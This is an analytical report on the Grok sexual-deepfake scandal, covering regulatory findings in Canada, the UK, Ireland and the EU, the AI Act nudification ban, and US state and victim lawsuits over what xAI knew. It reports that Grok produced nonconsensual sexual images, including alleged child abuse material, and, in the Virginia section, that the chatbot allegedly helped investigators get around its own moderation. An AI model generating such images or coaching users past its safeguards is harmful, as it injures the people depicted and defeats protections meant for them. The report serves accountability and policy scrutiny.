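The Commissioner accepted that both companies had a legitimate business interest in offering an image generator, but not one that made sexualised deepfakes of real people without their consent. With "forethought and anticipation", they could have built strong safeguards before launch and still offered a useful tool at a similar cost. The Commissioner acknowledged that checking the consent of everyone in a photograph might be impractical on a service like X or Grok. But the companies had created this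 difficulty by the way they chose to build and release the product, so they needed safeguards that effectively prevented such deepfakes.

### What the companies had foreseen

The most damaging evidence came from the companies' own privacy impact assessments, which were supposed to identify how their products might harm people's privacy. In its assessment of Grok, xAI recognised that someone could use a language model to make photorealistic images for "sexual exploitation" or blackmail. But it rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk because of its existing safeguards. One further precaution was to limit the number of requests from people who hadn't logged in, so that xAI could more easily identify and ban anyone who misused Grok.

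Like Musk's warning and the January paywall, this precaution depends on identifying offenders. According to the Commissioner, xAI had not considered that large numbers of users might make sexualised deepfakes if its safeguards were inadequate. xAI had therefore foreseen the kind of misuse but not its scale. It can't easily claim that the misuse was a complete surprise, though the assessment doesn't show that anyone at xAI expected what happened in January.

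X Corp. had assessed the earlier image model, Aurora, but did not update the assessment to cover Grok Imagine until March 2026, about eight months after Grok Imagine's launch and two months after the scandal. In the updated document, X Corp. claimed that the events of late December showed "the effectiveness of this incident response protocol".

The Commissioner disagreed. The companies said they had activated their crisis protocol on 28 December and begun searching for offending content, but they took more than ten days to introduce technical measures to stop @Grok from making the images. The report calls this an "insufficient and untimely response".

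The Commissioner's office relied on written submissions from the companies and on public information, and its report doesn't describe any tests of Grok. To act quickly, the office combined its analysis of the two companies in one report. These limits make it harder to judge how well the newer safeguards worked, but they matter little for the finding on consent, since the companies admitted that they had no process for obtaining it.

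### What the companies agreed to do

The Commissioner recommended that X Corp. and xAI immediately suspend Grok Imagine on all their products until they could show that their safeguards were sufficient to prevent sexualised deepfakes. The companies refused, citing recently introduced measures. They disagreed with the finding as a whole and said they were taking "all reasonable steps necessary" to keep child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual intimate images off their services.

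The companies accepted the other recommendations. An independent auditor is to test the safeguards on @Grok, the Grok chat inside X and the standalone service every year, and the companies must provide statistics on how well the safeguards work. They must also show that they regularly look for deepfakes that get past the safeguards. Beyond what was recommended, they promised quarterly reports with supporting evidence. These reports could include the figures that xAI couldn't give the regulator for its app and website.

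Several commitments are due by about 11 December, six months after the report, so it is too early to say whether the companies have kept them. The Commissioner has little power to compel them because he can't issue orders under the current law, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026). He has asked Parliament for the power to issue orders and impose fines. The day before he published his findings, the government introduced a bill with new safety requirements for social media and AI chatbots.

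The finding could still influence other companies. Jasmine Samra, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, reads it as a warning that AI developers may be accountable for foreseeable misuse of their systems as well as for intended uses. On that reading, a company can't avoid responsibility just by showing that a user broke its rules.

### The British and Irish data protection cases

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), can examine conduct that Ofcom cannot. Data protection law can apply to a photograph that someone gives the standalone Grok app even if no other user ever sees the result. The ICO announced its investigation on 3 February, the same day Ofcom explained why it couldn't investigate illegal images made with the app. According to Ofcom, the ICO is examining whether X and xAI used people's data lawfully, fairly and transparently in developing and deploying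 Grok, and whether they built in safeguards against harmful altered images.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead EU privacy regulator for X, opened an inquiry that month. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes it as an investigation of xAI's use of data, but also quotes the regulator's statement of purpose, which names X's Irish company. The inquiry covers whether X had a lawful basis for using personal data, designed data protection into the service, and carried out a required impact assessment. The last question looks important because, according to the Canadian report, X Corp. updated its own assessment so late. But the Canadian report applied a different law, and the Irish regulator will have to reach its own view of X's documents.

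Neither regulator appears to have announced a decision by early December.

### The EU bans nudification tools

On 2 December 2026, the EU began to apply the AI Act's ban on AI systems that make nonconsensual intimate images or CSAM (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban covers companies that provide AI systems, so it can apply to xAI directly, including for its app and website. The duty to assess risks under the Digital Services Act applies only to very large platforms.

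The Grok controversy helped bring about the EU's ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes. The Commission hadn't included a ban in the changes to the AI Act that it proposed in November 2025. In mid-January, during the controversy, the European Parliament announced that it would push for one, Eunews reports. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, initially thought existing laws, starting with the Digital Services Act, were sufficient, according to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*. In March the member states and Parliament each put a ban into their negotiating positions, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* recounts, and they agreed on the final law by the summer.

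For adults, the ban covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reproduces the conditions under which a provider breaks the ban. One is that the system is intended to make such material, as with a dedicated nudification app.

A general image tool such as Grok also breaks the ban if the prohibited images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", people can get them without significant technical changes to the system, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The provider must take foreseeable misuse into account and correct misuse that it observes or others report.

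These conditions would make it harder for xAI to blame "adversarial hacking", as Musk did on 14 January. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which introduced the ban, explains in its preamble that safeguards must account for foreseeable attempts to get around them. They must follow the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of prohibited images. A provider could still defend itself if someone defeated good safeguards in a way it couldn't reasonably have foreseen, or if it corrected a failure promptly. Showing only that a user had asked for the picture wouldn't be a sufficient defence.

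The ban also applies to "deployers", the AI Act's term for organisations or people using an AI system, but only if they use the system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. The definition excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so it probably doesn't cover most of the X users who used Grok to undress strangers in images in January. They would answer under criminal law, which the ban leaves in place. In Grok's case, the ban therefore applies mainly to the company, unlike Musk's warning, which applied only to users.

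Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who helped lead its work on the law, described this change without mentioning Musk. He said that victims had been left to seek a remedy after they found an image, and added, "Now we are stopping it at source" (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

### What the ban leaves out

McNamara's description is too broad, because the ban doesn't cover much of what @Grok posted. The European Union excluded realistic, partly nude pictures of adults that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexually explicit activity, so an ordinary picture of a woman in a bikini falls outside the ban even if she never agreed to it and finds it humiliating. Pictures of people in transparent clothing could fall within it if they reveal enough. The ban also doesn't cover nude pictures of unidentifiable adults, so xAI could keep Musk's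 rule allowing topless pictures of imaginary adults.

Legislators had a reason to stop there, since a ban on every unwanted picture of someone in swimwear could affect satire or apps that show people how clothes would look on them. The law's preamble justifies the restriction on free expression partly by its narrowness, and it exempts cartoonish pictures and edits that do not make an image more explicit. As a result, the ban would not have stopped the most common kind of picture from January.

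It is also unclear how well governments will enforce the ban. National authorities are mainly responsible and can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. A week before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

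Vergnolle questions whether new rules are better than vigorously enforcing the ones Europe already has. The criticism is fair for pictures that @Grok posted on X, since the Digital Services Act already required X to assess and reduce that risk. It is less persuasive for small nudification apps and for pictures that people make in the Grok app and never post, where the Act offers much less protection.

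The Commission has not finished its guidance on how the ban works. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission opened a consultation on its draft guidelines the day the ban took effect, and that people can comment until 8 January 2027.

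## January to November 2026: US states and victims sue over what xAI knew

Under the EU's new ban, a company can be at fault for images it should have foreseen. American states and victims go further, alleging that xAI knew people would use Grok to make sexual images of children and non-consenting adults, and released its image tools anyway. Their evidence is also relevant to Musk's denial of 14 January, because he wrote only about what he was aware of. It shows a good deal about what his companies knew by then, but much less about what he knew himself.

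### What insiders told reporters

Some people who worked on Grok came across sexual material involving children months before the scandal. Business Insider interviewed more than 30 current and former xAI workers for a report in September 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI under fire* (2025). Particle News' *xAI workers describe exposure to explicit material*, an aggregator's summary of that report, says staff described routinely seeing explicit material while training Grok, including AI-generated content involving the sexual abuse of children. One internal programme had workers transcribe users' chats, many of them explicit. The workers may have seen illegal content because Grok produced it or only because users asked for it, but either way people inside xAI had reason to expect such requests.

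On 2 February 2026, the Washington Post published a longer investigation, *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. It describes a waiver that xAI gave in spring 2025 to its human data team, which helped shape Grok's replies. The waiver asked team members to accept exposure to "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content". The article also reports that xAI's safety team had only two or three people and that staff at X had given warnings. According to Knobloch's *Media report*, the Post relied on documents and about half a dozen former employees.

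The waiver alone is weak evidence of bad intent, because people who train filters have to look at disturbing material and a company ought to warn them. The staffing figure is more significant because, according to SpaceX's filings, about 117 million people a month were using the product by the end of March 2026. Two or three people could have examined only a tiny fraction of what those users made. This supports the charge that xAI neglected safety, but it also means that fewer people could have found an illegal image and told Musk about it.

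The Post's investigation traced the problem to Musk. According to The Independent's summary, he pushed relentlessly for more sexual output to make Grok more popular, and under that pressure xAI cut safeguards and ignored employees' warnings.

Two unnamed sources gave more direct evidence about Musk in a report carried by the Californian television station KEYT. One source familiar with the situation at xAI said Musk had been unhappy about "over-censoring" on Grok "for a long time", and that at a meeting in the weeks before the scandal he "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok's image and video generator. The other, familiar with the situation at X, said staff had consistently raised concerns about inappropriate content from Grok, including with Musk. Around the time of the meeting, three members of xAI's small safety team, including Vincent Stark, the head of product safety, announced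 that they were leaving.

If the second source is right, Musk had heard complaints about Grok's output before he wrote his denial. But the claim comes from one person, and "inappropriate content" could mean adult nudity or the abusive text Grok had also produced.

Former employees described Musk's attitude to The Verge in similar terms. According to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, one said that Musk deliberately pushed for a less restricted model and regarded safety measures as censorship. The same person said there was "zero safety whatsoever" at xAI. That must be an exaggeration, since Grok refused some requests and the company reported some users. The description of Musk's views is easier to believe because he publicly called the British government's response censorship.

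Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, has put his name to a similar claim. He sued xAI and SpaceX in a California state court in June (his lawyers' complaint is Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026)). He says he repeatedly told his supervisors that xAI was failing to prioritise safety, and that the company fired him in September 2025 before he could give a planned presentation on the subject to its leaders (Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026)). If he is telling the truth, his supervisors had a warning, but the leaders may never have heard it.

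Although former employees can have grievances and Kim wants something from the court, several outlets found people who described the same priorities. None of these people appears to have said that anyone showed Musk a Grok-generated naked image of a child.

### xAI's reports to the child protection centre

NCMEC, the American child protection centre that passes companies' reports to the police, said xAI filed no reports of AI-made abuse material in 2024, according to Particle News. In 2025 the company filed more than 135,000 reports of suspected exploitation.

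The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) summarises what NCMEC told the committee's Republican chairman, Chuck Grassley. More than 90% of xAI's reports, or at least 121,500, initially contained too little information about the user for anyone to act on them. NCMEC staff visited xAI's headquarters to discuss the problem and were eventually "forced to escalate the situation to X Corp." After X Corp. intervened, xAI sent all the reports again with fuller details, including users' locations.

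xAI tells this story differently. In a letter to Grassley, Fernández (2026), who heads the company's government affairs for the Americas, wrote that NCMEC gave it feedback in late 2025 and that xAI "promptly" arranged a meeting. He did not mention X Corp.'s intervention. By 10 January 2026, he wrote, xAI had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users, and every report it filed in 2026 included the additional information.

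The missing details probably reflect carelessness more than concealment, because a company that wanted to hide abuse would hardly file 135,000 reports about it. Other companies did worse, including Amazon, whose AI services filed 1.1 million reports, none of them usable. NCMEC left xAI off its list of poor reporters for 2025, presumably because of the resubmissions. NCMEC later told Grassley that all eight companies he was investigating had significantly improved, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*.

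The gaps in xAI's reports weaken Musk's warning to users on 3 January. For most of 2025, xAI had been sending NCMEC reports that would not have let the police identify the user, and it was still replacing them in the week he posted the warning.

#### What the reports show about knowledge

A company reports to NCMEC when it suspects exploitation, whether or not its own model made an image. Across all companies, NCMEC received over 7,000 reports in 2025 of users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM, and over 30,000 of users attempting to make it from an uploaded file and a written request. More than 145,000 reports were about users who engaged with or altered an illegal file without a written request. In another 133,000, NCMEC couldn't tell what role AI had played. NCMEC did not publish this breakdown for xAI alone.

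Some reports are also wrong, though xAI's error rate is unknown. The Senate Judiciary Committee said TikTok routinely reported content unrelated to child exploitation.

Despite these limits, the reports are the best evidence of what xAI knew before the denial, because the company has confirmed them in writing. Four days before Musk wrote "literally zero", xAI had finished sending NCMEC better information on 28,255 users it had reported. Its staff therefore knew that many people were trying to exploit children with its products. Given the number of reports, Grok had probably complied in some cases.

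This does not prove what Musk knew. A company's child safety staff can know something that its chief executive doesn't, and software can flag an image and file a report before any manager sees it. Fernández did not say who had received NCMEC's feedback, and the committee's summary doesn't name the person at X Corp. who intervened. Musk could even have known about the reports and still written his post honestly, if he thought they concerned uploads and requests that Grok had refused.

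On 8 April, Grassley (2026) wrote to Musk as xAI's chief executive, told him that the company was one of eight that together accounted for 81% of the centre's reports, and asked for all records of NCMEC's feedback. Fernández replied. Since that letter, Musk can't easily say that nobody has told him about the reports, but it came almost three months after his denial.

#### The rise in January

Oregon's lawsuit, described below, relies on other figures. xAI and X Corp. together filed 116,850 reports in December 2025 and 220,234 in January 2026, an increase of 88%. The state presents this as evidence that Grok's safeguards were inadequate.

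The increase is consistent with the surge in images, but other causes may have contributed. X Corp. also reports ordinary uploads, which are unrelated to Grok. Some of the January reports may be old ones that xAI was resubmitting, if NCMEC counts those again. Both companies may also have searched harder once the scandal broke, which would have raised the count even if the amount of illegal material had not increased.

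xAI's own totals are hard to reconcile too. Fernández told Grassley in April that the company had already filed more than 127,000 reports in 2026. In July, in its suit against a Grok user, xAI gave a figure of 73,604 for the year. The first total may include resubmissions, or the second may cover only certain kinds of report, but they can't both be full counts of the same thing.

### California, and a letter from 35 attorneys general

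California acted first. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of xAI on 14 January and called Grok's role in producing the images "shocking" (Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026)). Two days later he sent the company a cease and desist letter demanding that it stop conduct he considered illegal.

According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, the state gave xAI five days to confirm what it was doing. Bonta cited California's criminal laws on child sexual abuse material and intimate images, its law on unfair business practices, and a civil statute that lets people sue over sexually explicit deepfakes of themselves. His demand covered sexual images of anyone who appears to be under 18, so xAI could not answer it just by pointing out that the person shown was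 imaginary.

xAI's answer does not appear to be public. California had evidently not sued by 23 November, since Stanciuc (2026), in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*, described those two states' cases as the first state lawsuits against SpaceX.

Later in January, 35 attorneys general sent xAI a joint letter. *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI*, published by the Maryland Attorney General's Office, lists signatories from Utah, Kansas and Idaho as well as New York and Illinois, so Musk could not easily dismiss the letter as a campaign by Democrats. The coalition asked how xAI would make Grok incapable of producing nonconsensual intimate images and CSAM, eliminate the images it had already made, and take action against the users responsible. It also wanted X users to be able to decide whether Grok could edit their pictures.

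Only the demand for action against users matched Musk's warning; the others were for steps that only his companies could take. xAI had already introduced some restrictions, but the attorneys general insisted on proof that these worked and would last, according to KRMG's *OK AG, along with 34 others, sign letter* (2026).

Baltimore sued before any state did. It filed its case against X Corp., xAI and SpaceX on 24 March under the city's consumer protection ordinance, seeking civil penalties and a court order (City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026)). According to Insurance Journal (2026), the city objects that the companies promoted Grok as a safe, general-purpose assistant for everyday people.

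In July, xAI sued first in Minnesota, asking a federal court to block a state law that would curb the use of apps and websites to make nonconsensual sexual images, as National Memo's *Musk Fighting To Protect AI Apps (Such As Grok)* (2026) reports. The headline is partisan and overstates the point, because a company can object to how a law is written without defending the images. But xAI was fighting a state limit on nudification tools while telling other courts that its users were to blame for misusing one.

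### The Virginia and Oregon complaints

Virginia and Oregon, whose attorneys general are both Democrats, sued on 23 November in separate but coordinated cases. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) lists Oregon's defendants as SpaceX, X Corp. and two companies that now carry on xAI's business. Musk is not a defendant, so Oregon can win without proving what he knew.

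The states are suing under consumer protection law. Their basic claim is that the companies told customers Grok and X were safe when they knew otherwise. This partly avoids the question of who made an image, because a company may argue that a user is responsible for a picture, but it can't blame the user for its own description of its safeguards. Section 230, which protects companies from liability for users' posts, is also less help against a claim about a company's own statements.

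Oregon alleges that the companies misrepresented Grok's safety features, failed to disclose known risks and engaged in "unconscionable" practices. Both states cite the companies' "zero tolerance" of child sexual exploitation, a phrase that Fernández also used in his letter to Grassley. The companies could reply that the phrase describes a rule and that they reported and suspended people who broke it. In October, a SpaceX official gave the New York City Council more specific assurances about Grok's protections, which are easier to test. The states say Virginia's own tests contradict them.

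Virginia's investigators tried Grok shortly before the state sued and found its protections "inconsistent and ineffective", according to Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026). They say the chatbot helped them get around its moderation and never asked whether the person in a picture was real or had consented. Le Fil IA, a French site, publishes AI-written summaries without human review, in this case of a *Wired* article, so its details need some caution. But The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) also quotes the allegation that Grok advises users on evading its limits.

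#### The alleged motive

Virginia alleges that Musk personally led the decision to build a strategy on sexual content. According to The Record, the state says that he and his colleagues "saw a market opportunity for more profits", and that the company deliberately removed industry-standard safeguards to push a "lagging product" to tens of millions of new users.

The states support this partly with Musk's public posts. According to Le Fil IA, he celebrated the Grok app topping the App Store in one country after another during an international outcry over the undressing of women. Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, adds that he praised a spike in X's user growth. The posts show that he welcomed the new users, but not that he had weakened the safeguards to attract them. French prosecutors have a similar gap in the evidence for their suspicion about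 the companies' value.

Virginia also points to marketing that gave Grok a "rebellious streak". The Record treats this as a sign that executives were fully aware people could use Grok to make CSAM. That goes too far, because a chatbot can be irreverent without being able to undress people in photos. The "spicy" mode is better evidence, since xAI built it to produce sexual content, but selling adult nudity doesn't show that xAI knowingly allowed sexual images of children. Internal messages about which filters to remove, and why, could show whether it did.

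Oregon describes the missing protections in more detail, alleging that xAI lacked adequate red-teaming, in which testers attack a system before release to find out how people might misuse it. It also alleges that the company did too little to filter requests and outputs, did not have independent evaluators check the product, and failed to monitor the methods users were developing to get past its limits. In August 2025, Consumer Federation of America (2025) and other consumer groups had publicly asked for an investigation of Grok Imagine. When they tested it that month, the "spicy" option was not available for real photographs users uploaded, so xAI had at least seen the need for that limit before the scandal.

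#### The instructions about young people

The states quote safety instructions for Grok that, according to Le Fil IA, included "assume good faith" and a note that the words "teenage" and "girl" do not necessarily refer to a minor.

The statement about the words is true. Many people call adult women girls, and an 18- or 19-year-old is both a teenager and an adult. A chatbot that treated either word as a sign of abuse would refuse many innocent requests, such as one for a story about a girl band. The problem is applying the same assumption to sexual images. A wrong guess about age does little harm in an innocent picture, but in a sexual one it can produce CSAM. A cautious company would have the system refuse sexual requests when age is unclear.

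If the instructions are genuine and applied to image requests, they would show that someone at xAI had considered how users might describe young people and had chosen the permissive reading. The company would then find it harder to say it hadn't foreseen the problem, but the instructions would not show that Musk wrote or read them.

#### What the states want

Both states are asking for civil penalties, their legal costs, the return of illegal profits and orders against the alleged practices, according to The Record. *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (Blair and Lewis, 2026) reports that Virginia wants up to $2,500 for each violation. The total would depend on how the court counts violations. The maximum would be $2.5 billion if it found one for each of a million Virginian account holders, but negligible for SpaceX if it counted each misleading statement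 once.

Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, worries that companies this large treat fines as an ordinary expense, Le Fil IA reports. The two states have hired a private law firm. They cite Meta's settlement that summer with 51 states and territories as a model. Meta admitted no fault in that settlement but agreed to substantial product changes to protect minors.

### Musk's knowledge and his companies'

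The evidence varies greatly in quality. "Document" in the table means that the company, a public body or an organisation has published the text.

| Evidence | Date | Kind | Whose knowledge it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer groups' request for an investigation | August 2025 | Document | xAI, if it followed public criticism |
| Workers' exposure to AI-made abuse content | By September 2025 | Reporting | xAI's staff |
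| Kim's complaints about safety | By September 2025 | Allegation | His supervisors |
| Safety team of two or three | 2025 | Reporting | xAI's management |
| Over 135,000 reports to NCMEC | 2025 | Document | xAI, and later X Corp. |
| Staff raising inappropriate content with Musk | Before or during the scandal | Reporting, one unnamed source | Musk |
| Resubmitted reports on 28,255 users | By 10 January 2026 | Document | xAI |
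| Grassley's letter | 8 April 2026 | Document | Musk, after his denial |
| Instructions on "teenage" and "girl" | Unknown | Allegation | xAI |
| Musk leading a strategy based on sexual content | Before the scandal | Allegation | Musk |

The documents from before 14 January concern the companies, while the evidence about Musk from that period consists of unnamed sources and allegations. His denial could still be false, but nobody has publicly produced a message, meeting note or witness that would prove it.

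### The victims' lawsuits

Unlike the states, people shown in the images have to connect the companies' conduct to a particular injury. Most of them argue that xAI should have built a safer product. On 23 January, the plaintiffs in a class action, which lets a few people sue on behalf of many in the same position, told a federal court in California that xAI knew the danger to women and girls. They allege that it chose to "capitalize on the internet's seemingly insatiable appetite" for humiliating images, according to Bloomberg's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026).

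Three teenagers from Tennessee also sued. Dupré reports their allegation that abusers used photographs from a high school yearbook and a homecoming event to make illegal sexual material of one of them, which spread online. If Grok made a naked picture of the girl before 14 January, Musk's "literally zero" was wrong about Grok's output, whether or not he knew about it.

In what appears to be the same case, the law firm Lieff Cabraser later added two plaintiffs who allege that someone used the Grok app to turn their family photographs into CSAM. They also accuse xAI of obstructing the police investigation. This charge is more serious than poor design because it concerns what xAI did after it learned of a particular suspect, and it conflicts with the promise that X would work with the police. The amended complaint also names Stability AI, whose freely available models other firms allegedly used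 to build nudification apps.

A class action from August goes further in its claims about what xAI knew. The plaintiff alleges that xAI lets Grok create nonconsensual sexual images, including CSAM, and then trains the chatbot on them, as Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reports. If this is true, xAI would have been keeping illegal images in its own data, and training on them may have made Grok better at producing more. But a company can collect training data automatically without anyone looking at each picture, so the plaintiff would need to show who knew what the data contained. Outsiders can't check the claim without access to xAI's records.

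#### Ashley St. Clair and Jess Asato

St. Clair's case bears on Musk's awareness more than the others do. She had complained publicly about Grok's pictures of her several days before his denial, and because she is the mother of one of his children, he had more personal reason to notice her complaint than almost any other. But the two were already in a custody dispute, and it is not publicly known whether he had read her account or believed it.

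xAI's own suit against her in Texas, over her decision to sue in New York, depends on her having accepted the company's terms as a user. She can reply that her complaint has little to do with her own use of Grok, because strangers asked for the pictures. Someone with no account at all would have an even better answer. If xAI won this point, it could move claims by its users to a court it had chosen, but it would not have shown that it was free of blame for the images.

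Jess Asato, a Labour member of the British parliament, is also suing xAI. JURIST describes the aim as stopping Grok from generating sexualised images. A court order to that effect would protect people before such images spread, whereas damages are paid only afterwards.

### The companies' defences

The company answered Virginia and Oregon the day they sued, in a much more serious tone than "Legacy Media Lies". A spokesperson told Newsweek that "Protecting children is non-negotiable" and that explicit images of minors, or of real people who had not consented, had no place on X or in Grok. The spokesperson said the people who tried to make such images had deliberately broken the terms of service and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and that the company "acted promptly" when some of them succeeded.

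This restates Musk's January position more carefully. It still blames users, but it accepts that some of them succeeded, and it doesn't repeat his claim that he knew of no such images. Two findings count against it. AI Forensics found that people got many of the January pictures with plain requests, and Canada's privacy regulator found that the companies took more than ten days to stop @Grok from making them.

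The spokesperson also said that xAI's classifiers, programs that sort content into categories, screen every request before Grok makes an image and check every image afterwards. The spokesperson did not say when xAI introduced them. If xAI already had them in December, they failed on a very large scale, and if it added them later, Oregon can argue that they were available all along. Checking every image should also give xAI records of what the classifiers flagged, which the plaintiffs will presumably want to see.

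SpaceX has been more open with investors than Musk was with the public. Askhoma's *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*, a copy of a *Wired* article, reports that the company disclosed investigations into allegations that people had used Grok to make sexualised images of apparent minors. The company also told investors that it was defending several class actions and could lose access to some markets if there was further misuse. These disclosures aren't an admission, because a company has to report such risks whether or not the allegations are true.

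As of early December 2026, no court in the cases brought by the states, Baltimore or the victims appears to have ruled on whether xAI or X Corp. is liable for Grok's images. If a judge lets one of these cases proceed, the plaintiffs can demand internal messages and question employees under oath about matters such as whether anyone had told Musk what Grok was making.
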